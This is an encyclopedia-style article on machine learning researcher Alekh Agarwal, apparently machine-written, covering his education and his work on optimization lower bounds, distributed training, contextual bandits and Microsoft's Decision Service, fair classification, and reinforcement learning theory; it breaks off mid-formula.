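# Alekh Agarwal: education, research career and work at Google

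## Education at IIT Bombay and Berkeley, and the doctoral research on optimization

Alekh Agarwal is a machine learning theorist on the Learning Theory team at Google. According to Google Research's page *Alekh Agarwal*, most of his research is on reinforcement learning and other forms of interactive learning. He earned a B.Tech. in computer science and engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay in 2007 and a PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2012. He worked at Microsoft Research from 2012 until 2021, when he moved to Google Research. According to IIT Bombay's alumni profile, he led the reinforcement learning group at Microsoft Research.

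In the same profile, Agarwal names Statistical Foundations of Machine Learning, taught by Soumen Chakrabarti, as a favorite undergraduate course. He says the course and the discussions that grew out of it first made him curious about the area, and he calls them "the bedrock of my career." He was publishing by then. BibSLEIGH, a computer science bibliography, lists papers of his at the KDD conference in 2006 and at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in 2007. It also lists Chakrabarti as one of his co-authors.

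He entered learning theory, the study of how well a program can predict or decide after a limited number of examples. Such a program has adjustable numbers called parameters. Its loss is a number that grows with how wrong a prediction was, and training means searching for the parameters with the smallest average loss. A method's sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to reach a given accuracy.

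The search is easiest to analyze when the loss is a convex function of the parameters, which roughly means that its graph is shaped like a bowl. A straight line between any two points on the graph never runs below the graph, so a point that is lowest in its own neighborhood is lowest overall. The standard tool on very large datasets is the stochastic gradient method, which picks an example at random, computes the slope (the gradient) of the loss on that example, moves the parameters a small step downhill and repeats. Each step takes little computation but is noisy, because it ignores the rest of the data.

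Much of Agarwal's later work is about learners that have to act as well as predict. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and a reward is a number for how good the outcome was. Regret is how much less total reward the learner gets than the best fixed choice or policy in hindsight would have gotten. If a program shows 1,000 ads and gets 30 clicks, and always showing the single best ad would have gotten 50, its regret is 20 clicks.

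The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Peter Bartlett and Martin Wainwright as Agarwal's advisers at Berkeley and "Computational Trade-offs in Statistical Learning" as his thesis. He received PhD fellowships from Microsoft Research and Google, according to the Princeton notice for his talk *Computation meets Statistics*, written when he was in his fifth year.

The thesis title refers to a gap between two fields. Statistical theory explained well how error falls as the data grows, and optimization theory explained well how fast algorithms run. According to the description of the NeurIPS workshop *Computational Trade-offs in Statistical Learning*, the two had received little joint study. The gap matters when computing time, rather than data, is scarce. In a January 2012 Microsoft Research talk, *Computational Trade-Offs in Statistical Learning*, Agarwal set out the goal of working out how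 estimation error depends on the sample size, the number of parameters and the computing budget together. He presented limits that apply to every method, fast algorithms for problems with more parameters than data, and ways to spread the work over many machines.

### What no method can beat

Agarwal, Bartlett, Pradeep Ravikumar and Wainwright established the limits in *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization* (2010). They used a model that Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin had introduced decades earlier. In this model, an optimization method can learn about the function it must minimize only by querying an "oracle" at points of its choice. The oracle returns a noisy estimate of the function's value and slope at each point, and the noise is bounded in size and averages out to zero. They measured computation by the number of queries, T,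 and studied the error that the best possible method makes on the function that is worst for it.

If the function is convex with slope at most L, and the search region contains a box that extends a distance r from the center along each of d coordinates, then for large T no method can guarantee an error below a constant times L·r·√(d/T). If the function is also strongly convex, meaning its curvature stays above some fixed positive amount, the limit falls as 1/T instead. Plain stochastic gradient descent reaches the √(d/T) limit up to a constant. On a box, it also comes within logarithmic factors of the 1/T limit, which closely related methods match. These bounds therefore reflect the actual difficulty of the problem.

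The gap between the two rates is large in practice. Halving the error takes four times as many steps if it falls as 1/√T, but only twice as many if it falls as 1/T. A run that reaches an error of 0.1 after 1,000 steps would reach 0.01 after 100,000 steps at the slower rate and 10,000 at the faster one.

The proof treats optimization as a problem of guessing the biases of coins. It uses a family of functions, each tied to a list of d coins that land heads with probability either ½ + δ or ½ − δ. Any two functions in the family differ in at least a quarter of their coins, and they are far enough apart that no single point comes close to minimizing both. A method that optimizes well must therefore identify its list of coins. But the oracle's answers carry no more information than coin tosses, and one toss of a nearly fair coin carries at most about 16δ² units of information. Telling the lists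 apart takes information proportional to d. With one toss per query, T queries are enough only if T·δ² is at least of order d. So δ must be at least about √(d/T), and the error scales with δ.

Nemirovski and Yudin had already proved a 1/√T bound, without the d, for regions whose shape matches how one measures the slope. The 2010 bounds recover that result in the cases it covers. For example, the largest box inside a round ball of radius 1 has r = 1/√d, so the d cancels. Dimension makes the problem harder when the region is itself a box, as it often is in machine learning, where people put upper and lower limits on each parameter. The same bounds hold even if each of the oracle's answers includes noisy second and higher derivatives.

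Sparsity does help. If the only guarantee is that no coordinate of the slope exceeds L, the limit on a box is generally of order d/√T. It drops to √(k²·log(d/k)/T) if the best point has only k nonzero coordinates. With 10,000 parameters of which 10 matter, that cuts the required number of steps by a factor of roughly 100,000, ignoring constants.

All of these statements are about the worst function in a class. *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (2014) gives some reason to doubt that such functions are rare. For convex functions that may have kinks, its information-theoretic bounds for the average case match the classical worst-case bounds, although the average is over a distribution of hard problems, not over problems met in practice.

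### Fast convergence with more parameters than data

Statistical problems often have structure that worst-case problems lack. *Fast global convergence of gradient methods for high-dimensional statistical recovery* (Agarwal, Negahban and Wainwright, 2011) showed how much a simple algorithm gains from that structure. Its leading example is the lasso, which fits a linear model by least squares while capping the sum of the absolute values of the parameters. The cap pushes most parameters to zero. The algorithm, projected gradient descent, takes a step downhill and then moves to the nearest point that respects the cap. Each step uses the whole dataset, so the gradients are exact and the limits for noisy oracles do not apply.

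Classical theory guarantees geometric convergence, where each step multiplies the error by some factor κ below 1, only for functions that are strongly convex everywhere. With 2,500 samples and 20,000 parameters, the function can't be strongly convex everywhere, because the parameters can always change in some direction without affecting any prediction on the data, and the function is flat in that direction. For such problems, most earlier guarantees were of slower convergence, with error falling as a power of 1/t after t steps.

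The analysis instead uses a weaker condition called restricted strong convexity. Take two parameter settings that differ by Δ, and measure how far the loss rises above its straight-line approximation between them. This rise must be at least (γ/2)·‖Δ‖² − τ·R(Δ)², where ‖Δ‖ is ordinary length, R is the quantity under the cap (for the lasso, the sum of absolute values), γ is a curvature and τ is a small tolerance. When Δ spreads over many coordinates, R(Δ) is large and the right-hand side is negative, so no curvature is required, but the loss must curve when Δ is concentrated on a few coordinates. The flat valley is therefore allowed as long as it does not run along sparse directions. A matching condition, restricted smoothness, bounds the rise from above. Agarwal and his coauthors then prove that the algorithm approaches the solution only along directions where the loss is curved.

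Under these conditions, the squared distance to the lasso solution after t steps is at most κᵗ times its starting value, plus a small remainder. With κ = 0.9, about 22 steps cut the first term to a tenth, and another 22 to a hundredth. The remainder persists but is of lower order than the distance between the lasso solution and the true parameters, which comes from having limited data. Once the squared distance has shrunk to about the size of the remainder, further optimization would gain nothing statistically. This is probably the clearest connection between computation and statistics in the thesis work, since the properties that make the parameters easy to estimate also make them fast to compute.

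For random data drawn from a normal distribution, the conditions hold with high probability once the sample size is at least of order s·log d, where s is the number of nonzero parameters. This requirement is not very restrictive, because no method can estimate the parameters consistently with fewer samples. The cap must also not exceed the sum of the absolute values of the true parameters, which is harder to ensure because nobody knows that sum in advance. A second theorem, for the version of the lasso that penalizes large parameters, needs only a loose upper limit on the sum, but it also requires a large enough penalty.

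The experiments used 2,500 samples and 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 parameters. On a logarithmic scale, the error fell in a straight line from the earliest steps in all three cases, but more slowly for larger problems. With the sample size scaled in proportion to s·log d, the three curves nearly coincided, as the theory predicts. The theory also covers low-rank matrix estimation, which recovers a large table of numbers from partial or noisy measurements.

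### Gradients that arrive late

When the data does not fit on one computer, several machines have to share the work, and waiting for the slowest one leaves the others idle. In *Distributed Delayed Stochastic Optimization* (2011), Agarwal and John Duchi, a fellow student at Berkeley, studied what happens when the machines don't wait. A master machine holds the parameters. Workers compute gradients on their own share of the data and send them to the master, which updates the parameters as soon as it receives a gradient. By then other workers' updates have already changed the parameters, so each gradient is out of date by some number of steps, τ.

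Earlier analysis, which allowed functions with kinks, gave an error bound of order √(τ/T) for a delay of τ after T updates. With n workers taking turns, the delay is about n, so the bound becomes √(n/T). For sixteen workers, that is four times the bound for a single machine after the same number of updates. Agarwal and Duchi added the assumption that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually. Logistic regression and least squares both satisfy this on bounded data. With a smooth loss, a gradient from a few steps ago is still nearly right, because the parameters have not moved far. The error bound becomes a term of order 1/√T that does not involve the delay, plus terms of order τ²/T, up to a logarithm, that shrink faster as T grows. If each worker also averages over about n examples before reporting, the main term improves to 1/√(nT), which is the best possible for n machines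 even without delay.

The asymptotic result applies only after a very large number of updates. In the turn-taking scheme, the full bound for n workers and T updates is n³/T + 1/√(nT), and the second term dominates only once T exceeds n⁷. For ten workers that is ten million updates, constants aside. The paper therefore proposes a second design, in which machines pass averaged gradients up a tree to the master. The delay then depends on the height of the tree, which can grow as slowly as the logarithm of n, but the machines need more coordination.

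They tested the turn-taking scheme on about 800,000 Reuters news articles, training a classifier to recognize those about government. The speed-up was nearly proportional to the number of workers up to about 15, which suggests that the bound is pessimistic at small scale. However, this was a simulation in which they counted iterations and converted them to time by assuming that a message takes as long as one gradient computation. For years afterward, researchers studied exactly how much delay slows convergence, and *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) cites their paper.

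### The terascale system

Work on a real cluster led to a different conclusion about what to send between machines. In the blog post *Hadoop AllReduce and Terascale Learning*, John Langford, later a colleague at Microsoft Research, wrote that Agarwal "visited us last summer" and that the visit led to a breakthrough. Langford was then at Yahoo! Research, as were the other two co-authors, Olivier Chapelle and Miroslav Dudík. The journal version by Agarwal, Chapelle and colleagues (2014) dates all the experiments to May–October 2011.

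The main task was to predict whether a person will click on an online ad. In *A Reliable Effective Terascale Linear Learning System*, Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues (2011) trained a linear model, which multiplies each feature of the user, page and ad by a weight and adds up the results. They first checked whether they needed all the data. The model scored 0.4505 when trained on 1% of the examples, 0.4753 on 10% and 0.4856 on all of them (higher is better). Such small differences are worth money to an advertising business, so the researchers used all the data.

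The machines cooperate through an operation called AllReduce. Every machine starts with a number and ends with the sum of all the machines' numbers. They form a tree, pass partial sums up to the root and send the total back down. Applied to a long list of numbers, this adds up the gradients from a thousand machines in one call. Training then goes as follows:

1. Each machine makes one pass over its own share of the data with a stochastic gradient method.
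2. AllReduce averages the resulting weights. A machine counts for more on a given weight if it has seen more examples with the corresponding feature.
3. From that average, all the machines together run L-BFGS, a method that uses successive full gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss. AllReduce sums the gradients at every round.

The stochastic pass gets near the answer quickly but is poor at refining it, which L-BFGS does well. Starting from the average saved about 10 to 15 rounds. The weighting in step 2 made no real difference on the ad data, but on a second task, finding splice sites in human DNA, it raised the score from 0.3164 with a plain average to 0.4996.

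Much of the engineering went into reliability. The cluster ran Hadoop, common open-source software for processing data on many machines. Its usual MapReduce style starts a new job for every round. Replacing that with AllReduce cut a round from 1,690 seconds to 670 on the full ad data, and from 1,322 to 59 on a tenth of it. Slow machines were a bigger problem, because every machine had to wait for the slowest. In one test on 1,000 machines, the median computing time per round was about 34 seconds and the longest was 758. The team let Hadoop run duplicates of slow jobs and keep whichever copy finished first, which cut the longest time to 63 seconds.

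The largest run covered 16 billion examples on 1,000 machines, with about 16 million parameters and, by Langford's count, 2 trillion nonzero feature values. Ten passes over the data took 70 minutes, though the team reported that the cluster was not busy at the time. The system handled 500 million feature values a second, about five times what any one machine's network connection could carry. Langford concluded that no single-machine algorithm could match this speed, because one machine could not read the data that fast. On the DNA task, 500 machines were only 68 times faster than a published single-machine run, in part because the team had not implemented that method's way of avoiding a 3-terabyte expansion of the data.

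The paper also criticizes Agarwal's own earlier delayed-gradient method, grouping it with other schemes that send an update after every small batch of examples. It finds that such schemes communicate too much when the model has millions of parameters. On 500 machines, a synchronized scheme of this type took 40 hours to make twenty passes over the DNA data, while L-BFGS needed less than one hour. Communication accounted for the whole difference. The 2011 theory had counted iterations and assumed that sending a message took little time, which is reasonable for some problems but not for this one.

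Agarwal and his coauthors claimed novelty only for the way they combined the parts, and they released the code in Vowpal Wabbit, Langford's open-source learning program. In *Statistically adaptive learning for a general class of cost functions (SA L-BFGS)*, Purpura, Walsh and colleagues (2012) called Vowpal Wabbit with AllReduce the "current best system" and reported beating it with a modified L-BFGS, which they tested on data from the Chinese internet company Tencent.

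## Microsoft Research New York: learning from partial feedback

Agarwal joined Microsoft Research in 2012. Microsoft's pages for two of his early talks, *Stochastic Optimization and Sparse Statistical Recovery* and *Representation, Modeling and Computation*, list him as a postdoctoral researcher at its New York laboratory but give no end date. The second talk, still close to his thesis, presented an algorithm that learns to describe each data point as a combination of a few basic elements and provably finds the right elements given enough data.

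His main subject soon became learning from partial feedback, in which an algorithm is told how good its own choice was but not how good the alternatives would have been. Langford and Dudík, his co-authors on the terascale system, were now at Microsoft too, as was Robert Schapire, a learning theorist from Princeton. Daniel Hsu of Columbia University worked with them on several papers, and DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists Akshay Krishnamurthy as a frequent co-author from 2015 on. Much of what they wrote together is about learning from partial feedback.

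### The contextual bandit

In ordinary classification, the correct label shows how good every possible prediction would have been. A news site gets much less information, because it learns only whether a reader clicked on the headline it showed. Researchers call this the contextual bandit problem, a name that Microsoft Research's *Research Collection* (2020) dates to 2007. Each round has three steps:

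1. The learner observes a context, such as the reader's location and browsing history.
2. It picks one of K actions, such as which headline to show.
3. It observes the reward for that action, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

A learner that always shows the option it currently rates highest may never detect that readers prefer another, so it has to explore by sometimes picking an action to learn about it. If it explores by choosing at random and records the probability of each choice, researchers can also use the same data to evaluate policies that nobody has run.

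Suppose a site shows each of 1,000 readers one of four headlines, each with probability 1/4. A new policy would choose each reader's headline by location. About 250 readers will have seen the headline that the new policy would have chosen for them. Each click from these readers counts as 1 ÷ 1/4 = 4, so 30 clicks give an estimate of 120 clicks per 1,000 readers under the new policy. Clicks from the other readers count as zero. The estimate is right on average because each click that the policy would have earned had a one-in-four chance of appearing in the log.

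This method, inverse propensity scoring, is noisy when probabilities are small. If the site had shown a headline with probability 1/100, one click on it would count as 100. A common remedy is the "doubly robust" estimator, which Dudík, Langford and Lihong Li published in 2011. It starts from a model's prediction of the reward and uses the reweighted data only to correct the model's errors. A more accurate model requires smaller corrections, which add less noise.

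### Taming the Monster

The other half of the problem is deciding how to explore. Here regret compares the learner with the best policy in some set of N policies, and the best possible regret after T rounds with K actions is of order √(KT·log N). Since only the logarithm of N matters, a learner can in principle compete with an enormous set of policies. But the algorithms that first achieved this regret kept a separate weight for every policy, which is impractical with billions of policies. Simpler methods that explore by choosing uniformly among the actions don't need these weights, but their regret is of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring the other factors, that is a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

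An algorithm can avoid going through the whole list of policies by using an ordinary learning program to search it. A cost-sensitive classification learner takes a set of contexts, with a score for each action in each context, and returns the policy with the highest total score. In 2011 Dudík, Hsu, Langford and others showed that access to such a learner is enough for optimal regret, but their algorithm needed on the order of T⁵ calls to it. According to *Bypassing the Monster* (2020), they called their work the "monster paper" because of its complexity.

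Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues (2014), in *Taming the Monster*, reduced this to fewer than one call per round. Their algorithm, ILOVETOCONBANDITS, keeps weights on a small number of policies. In each round it draws a policy at random according to the weights and usually takes the action that this policy recommends, while leaving every action a small minimum probability. It recomputes the weights only occasionally, for example after rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The new weights must meet two conditions:

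- **Exploitation.** The weighted average of the policies' estimated regret must be small.
- **Exploration.** For every policy in the set, the algorithm must be likely enough to take the actions that the policy would choose. The average of 1/probability over past contexts may be at most 2K plus an allowance that grows with the policy's estimated regret.

The average in the exploration condition limits the noise in a policy's estimated reward. With four actions, choosing uniformly would make this average 4 for every policy. The condition allows an average of up to 8 for the policy that currently looks best, and more for policies that look worse. The algorithm can therefore estimate the rewards of good policies precisely without using many rounds on bad ones.

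Each policy has its own exploration condition, so checking them one at a time would bring back the original difficulty. Instead, the algorithm finds the most badly violated condition by solving a classification problem. It gives each action in each past context a score equal to its reweighted reward plus a bonus, which is large if the current weights rarely lead to that action. A single call to the learner then finds the policy with the highest total score, whose condition is furthest from being met. The algorithm raises that policy's weight and repeats until no condition is violated.

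This loop ends quickly because every increase in a weight lowers a certain quantity by at least a fixed amount, and that quantity can't fall below zero. It combines the estimated regret with how far the action probabilities are from uniform. Over T rounds, the algorithm makes about √(KT/log N) calls, up to logarithmic factors. With 10 actions, a million policies and a million rounds, that is roughly 850 calls, ignoring constants, while T⁵ would be 10³⁰. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that in the worst case, any weights that meet the exploration condition must be spread over about this many policies, so an algorithm of this design can't do much better.

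The regret guarantee matches the optimal rate up to a logarithmic factor in T. It assumes that the learner solves its problems exactly and that contexts and rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Even excluding the learner's own computation, running time grows as (KT)^1.5, which is too slow for large applications. The experiment therefore used Online Cover, a faster variant that updates a fixed number of policies after each example, but the proofs do not apply to it.

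The test used 781,265 news documents. The program guessed each document's category and learned only whether its guess was right. Online Cover was wrong 5.3% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a standard classifier that saw every correct label. Another algorithm, LinUCB, which picks the action with the best plausible reward under a linear model, was wrong 12.8% of the time and took 59 hours, compared with 12 seconds for Online Cover. But Online Cover did best with one policy and a little random choice, so this test is weak evidence for spreading weight over many policies.

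Later researchers found methods that need less computation but make stronger assumptions. The method in *Bypassing the Monster* needs much less, but it assumes that the learner's class of models contains the true relation between contexts, actions and rewards. This line of work was still active in February 2026, when *Taming the Monster Every Context* appeared.

### Does careful exploration pay?

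Alberto Bietti, then a visitor to the New York lab, tested these methods with Agarwal and Langford on a much larger scale. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, took 525 datasets for classification with one correct label, 5 with several correct labels and 3 with graded costs. They turned each into a contextual bandit by hiding the outcome of every action except the chosen one. They compared five main methods:

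- **Greedy** always takes the action that looks best and never explores on purpose.
- **ε-greedy** does the same but picks uniformly at random a small fraction of the time.
- **Bagging** trains several policies on random resamples of the data and randomizes among their choices.
- **Cover-NU** is a version of Online Cover that randomizes only among actions that at least one of its policies recommends.
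- **RegCB**, from a 2018 paper by Dylan Foster, Agarwal and others, keeps every model that fits the past data nearly as well as the best one. It picks the action with the lowest loss that any of these models predicts.

RegCB did best overall, and greedy was a close second. On 330 datasets not used to choose the settings, RegCB had only 7 more statistically significant wins than losses against greedy. By the same measure, greedy led Cover-NU by 10 and ε-greedy by 54. Greedy probably did well because the contexts vary so much that it ends up trying different actions anyway.

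This result is weaker evidence against careful exploration than it looks. Of the 525 single-label datasets, 404 had only two actions, which leaves little to explore. On the 89 held-out datasets with three or more actions, Cover-NU beat greedy by 6. It also did best when the researchers tuned every method separately for each dataset, although it had the most settings to tune. Greedy can fail arbitrarily badly on problems where deliberate exploration matters. None of the datasets changed over time the way news and its readers do.

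Details that theorists mostly ignore also had large effects. Recording a right answer as −1 and a wrong one as 0, instead of 0 and 1, made the greedy algorithm significantly better on 136 datasets and worse on 42.

Bietti and colleagues also used each method's log to estimate how well a policy that chooses at random would perform. The estimates were good with ε-greedy's log but poor with the logs of greedy, RegCB and Cover-NU, because these methods had hardly tried the actions that looked bad. A company that wants to use its log to test new ideas may therefore accept somewhat worse choices today.

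### From the Decision Service to Azure Personalizer

That kind of testing was the main selling point of the Decision Service, a general system for contextual bandits that Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*. An A/B test, the usual way to compare two versions of a website, shows each version to a different random group of users. The data required grows in proportion to the number of versions, but with reweighted logs it grows only with the logarithm of that number, because each observation helps to score every policy that would have made the same choice. The team calculated that the data needed for 21 A/B tests would be enough to evaluate a billion policies.

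The service repeatedly explores, logs each decision with its probability, learns a better policy with Vowpal Wabbit and deploys it. Errors in the logging step had caused many of the failures that the team had seen. For example, an editor may override the headline that the algorithm chose, and the system may then log the editor's headline with the probability of the original one. When the team simulated this error for 10% of the choices in data from the news site MSN, estimated and actual performance differed by a factor of 3. The service avoids this by recording the choice and its probability at the moment of decision. It also waits a fixed time for every reward (ten minutes at MSN), so that articles that attract quick clicks get no advantage.

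At MSN, A/B tests compared the service with the order chosen by editors, which had beaten earlier attempts at machine learning. Clicks rose by more than 25% over two weeks on one part of the homepage, and by 5.3% on another part with ten times the traffic. Measures of longer-term engagement held steady or improved, and in early 2016 MSN made the service the default for all logged-in users. The media company Complex gained more than 30% over its editors' choices. At TrackRevenue, which optimizes the pages that ads lead to, revenue rose by 18% compared with a bandit algorithm that ignored context. The TrackRevenue result is the most informative about the method, because the baseline was similar except for its lack of context.

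MSN used ε-greedy exploration, choosing at random a third of the time, rather than the more sophisticated method in *Taming the Monster*. Continual retraining seems to have mattered more there. A policy trained on the first day's data earned 73% as many clicks on the second day, and 46% as many on the third, as policies trained on those days' own data.

Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the company released the research pilot as a preview of Azure Personalizer, a cloud service that other businesses could build into their own products. According to Agarwal's biography for the 2021 talk *Towards a Theory of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, his work at Microsoft led to the service. Some trials inside Microsoft had more modest results. In a test at Skype lasting a few weeks, Microsoft Research reported a 1.5% improvement in a measure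 of poor call quality.

Personalizer has probably closed. According to Microsoft's *Personalizer documentation*, customers could not create new Personalizer resources from September 20, 2023, and the service was due to retire on October 1, 2026.

The Decision Service won the first Industry Award for Excellence in Artificial Intelligence from SIGAI, the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Das (2019) announced the award in *Inaugural ACM SIGAI Industry Award goes to team from Microsoft*. The selection committee praised the research on contextual bandits, the range of Microsoft products that could use it and "the manifest cooperation between research and development efforts." The award went to the whole Real World Reinforcement Learning Team. ACM SIGAI's *Call for Nominations* names Langford and Rafah Hosn as its leaders and Agarwal as one of 31 other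 members. ACM dates the award to 2019, when it was presented at the IJCAI conference, though IIT Bombay gives the year as 2018.

### Learning in games

Agarwal won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2015 for work on a different problem, in which a learner interacts with other learners. *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, which he wrote with Syrgkanis, Luo and Schapire (2015), studies players who play the same game many times, such as bidders in repeated auctions. After each round, every player learns what each available strategy would have earned on average, so the feedback is not partial.

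Standard algorithms guarantee that a player's average regret per round falls as 1/√T, and no algorithm can do better against an adversarial opponent. But players who all use learning algorithms change their behavior gradually, which makes them fairly predictable. Earlier researchers had used this to achieve a rate of 1/T, but only for two players with directly opposed interests. The 2015 paper extends the idea to any number of players and to games in which their interests partly coincide.

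The algorithms have a "recency bias." In its simplest form, a player counts the last round's payoffs twice, which amounts to guessing that the next round will resemble the last one. For such an algorithm, a player's total regret is at most

α + β·(how much the player's payoffs changed) − γ·(how much the player's own strategy changed),

where the changes are squared and added up over all rounds, and α, β and γ are constants. One player's payoffs change only because other players change their strategies. When the bounds for all n players are added together, the negative terms therefore cancel the positive ones, provided that β is at most γ/(n−1)². What remains is αn, so the players' combined regret stays below a fixed number however long they play.

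The players' average combined payoff therefore approaches a guaranteed fraction of the best possible total at a rate of 1/T. The fraction depends on the game and can be well below one, because selfish players may settle on an outcome that is bad for the group. Each player's average regret falls as T^(−3/4). After 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the standard rate gives 0.01, the individual rate 0.001 and the group rate 0.0001.

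These rates hold only if every player uses an algorithm of this kind. Syrgkanis and colleagues therefore added a wrapper that keeps the fast rates in that case and falls back to roughly 1/√T against any other opponents. *Learning in Games* (2016), a follow-up by other researchers, showed that a much broader class of algorithms converges quickly, and improved the convergence speed by a factor of n.

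### Fair classification

Agarwal also used a game between two learners in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), written with Alina Beygelzimer, Dudík, Langford and Hanna Wallach. The aim is to find the most accurate classifier that satisfies a chosen definition of fairness. For example, demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group, while equalized odds requires the same rates of correct and mistaken positive decisions in every group.

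As in *Taming the Monster*, the method uses an ordinary learning program and changes only the problems it gives that program. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. The method adds a small penalty to each approval in the first group, subtracts one from each approval in the second, and retrains. One player in the game chooses a classifier that minimizes error plus these penalties, and the other raises the penalties wherever unfairness remains. After many rounds, the method returns a random mixture of the trained classifiers. The mixture's error is provably close to the lowest that any mixture from the same class can reach under the fairness constraint, and it violates the constraint only slightly.

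A second version tries a grid of possible costs and returns a single classifier. A single classifier is simpler to deploy than a random mixture, which might treat two identical applicants differently, but the grid search is practical only when there are few constraints.

Both versions are available in Fairlearn, an open-source project with a Python library for measuring and reducing differences in a model's output between groups (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023). *BiMi Sheets* (2025) explains that the reductions fit easily into existing software because the underlying program only has to train and predict, and needs no information about the fairness constraint or about who belongs to which group. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (2019) adapts the method to protect the privacy of the people in the training data. In the same year, Agarwal, Dudík and Zhiwei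 Steven Wu extended it from yes-or-no decisions to numerical predictions.

The guarantee covers one definition of fairness at a time, and someone has to choose it. Training also requires data on each person's group, which can be an obstacle where organizations may not collect it. The 2018 paper left learning without this data as an open problem.

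## Microsoft Research Redmond: the theory of reinforcement learning

Agarwal probably moved from Microsoft's New York research lab to its lab in Redmond, Washington, in 2018. According to the speaker biography for his 2020 talk *PC-PG*, he spent six years in the New York lab after his PhD, which he finished in 2012, and led the reinforcement learning group by the time of the talk. In December 2019 he was Principal Research Manager and led the group in Redmond, according to Microsoft Research's webinar page *Foundations of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

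Agarwal worked at Microsoft from 2012 to 2021, and IIT Bombay gives the same dates for his leadership of the Redmond reinforcement learning group. But he says in his biography for *Towards a Theory for Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* that he was a postdoc for the first two years, and the group seems to have started later. Adith Swaminathan, who joined Microsoft in 2017, writes in his CV that he founded it. Agarwal therefore led the group from 2019 at the latest until he left in 2021. Microsoft's New York lab and several of its other labs had their own reinforcement learning groups.

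Microsoft Research's *Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the company's main goal in this area as building systems that work without a simulator and with little data. Much of Agarwal's theory from these years is about how many trials a learner needs under such conditions.

### From one decision to many

In a contextual bandit, a choice affects only its own reward, whereas in reinforcement learning it also affects later situations. For example, a drug changes the patient's condition at the next visit, and so changes which treatments will work then.

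The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the process is in some state, and the learner picks an action and receives a reward. The state and action together determine the transition probabilities, which are the probabilities of each possible next state. Many papers also multiply a reward that comes t steps later by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value. If no single reward exceeds 1, the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Other papers drop the discount and end each episode after a fixed number of steps H, the horizon.

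When there are few states, a program can keep a table with an entry for each state and action, and theorists have known for decades how to explore efficiently. A table doesn't work when the learner observes its surroundings through a camera. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible values, so the learner hardly ever gets the same image twice. It needs function approximation, which uses a parametric model, such as a neural network, to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

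Function approximation alone is not enough, because the learner's own actions determine which data it sees. Suppose each episode has 20 steps, with four possible actions at each step. Only one sequence of actions earns a reward, and nothing the learner observes along the way indicates which one. The learner may then have to try a large share of the 4²⁰ (about a trillion) possible sequences.

### Bellman rank

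In *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016), Jiang, Krishnamurthy, Agarwal, Langford and Schapire found a condition that excludes such cases but holds in many familiar problems. Agarwal was still in New York at the time.

The learner starts with a set of N candidate value functions. A value function predicts the total future reward of taking a given action in a given situation, and its "greedy" policy picks the action with the highest prediction. A function's predictions at successive steps should agree. If it predicts 0.8, the learner receives 0.1, and it then predicts 0.5 for the rest, the later total is only 0.6, which leaves a gap of 0.2. The function's Bellman error under a policy is the average of this gap over the situations that policy leads to.

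The definition of Bellman rank uses a table for each time step, with a row for every candidate function and a column for every candidate's greedy policy. Each entry is the Bellman error of the row's function in the situations that the column's policy reaches. The Bellman rank is at most M if every table has rank at most M, which means that some M columns determine all the others. With a million candidates, a table has a trillion entries, but a learner that chose its columns well would need data from only M policies.

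A problem with few states has a low Bellman rank, because the rank is at most the number of states. For a robot that moves around a grid of 50 cells and sees only camera images, the rank is at most 50, however many images the camera can produce, as long as the current image is enough to predict values. Jiang and colleagues also proved that the rank is low in several standard models from control theory.

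Their algorithm, OLIVE, works by elimination:

1. Among the remaining candidates, pick the function that predicts the highest total reward from the start.
2. Run its greedy policy for some episodes. If the function's Bellman errors are small at every step, stop and return the policy.
3. Otherwise, choose a step where the error is large. Collect more episodes with a random action at that step, and discard every candidate that has a large error on this data.

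The optimism in step 1 matters because a function can be consistent even if its policy is bad. If a function predicts zero reward for everything and its policy chooses only worthless actions, its predictions are all correct. OLIVE doesn't choose this function while a candidate with a higher prediction remains. If the higher prediction is wrong, running that candidate's policy exposes the error.

The low rank guarantees that the process ends soon. Ignoring sampling noise, every surviving function has zero error in all the columns OLIVE has used so far at a given step. If a survivor has a nonzero error in a new column, that column can't be a linear combination of the earlier ones. At most M columns are linearly independent, so this can happen at most M times for each of the H steps.

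With K actions, OLIVE needs on the order of M²H³K·log(N)/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best total reward, which is at most 1. For M = 10, H = 20 steps, K = 4 actions, N = 1 million candidates and ε = 0.1, that is about 4 billion episodes, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, which is more than any real system could run. But doubling the number of steps multiplies this figure by only 8, while it squares the number of possible action sequences. For a single decision with M = 1, the formula reduces to the optimal rate for contextual bandits.

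OLIVE has to check every candidate function one at a time, which is infeasible for neural networks. Jiang and colleagues called this its biggest drawback, and they could not test OLIVE in practice until someone solved the problem.

### Learning the features

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *FLAMBE*, gave up some generality to get an algorithm that a computer could run. They studied low-rank Markov decision processes, in which the probability of moving from state x to state x′ after action a has the form

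T(x′ | x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), μ(x′)⟩.

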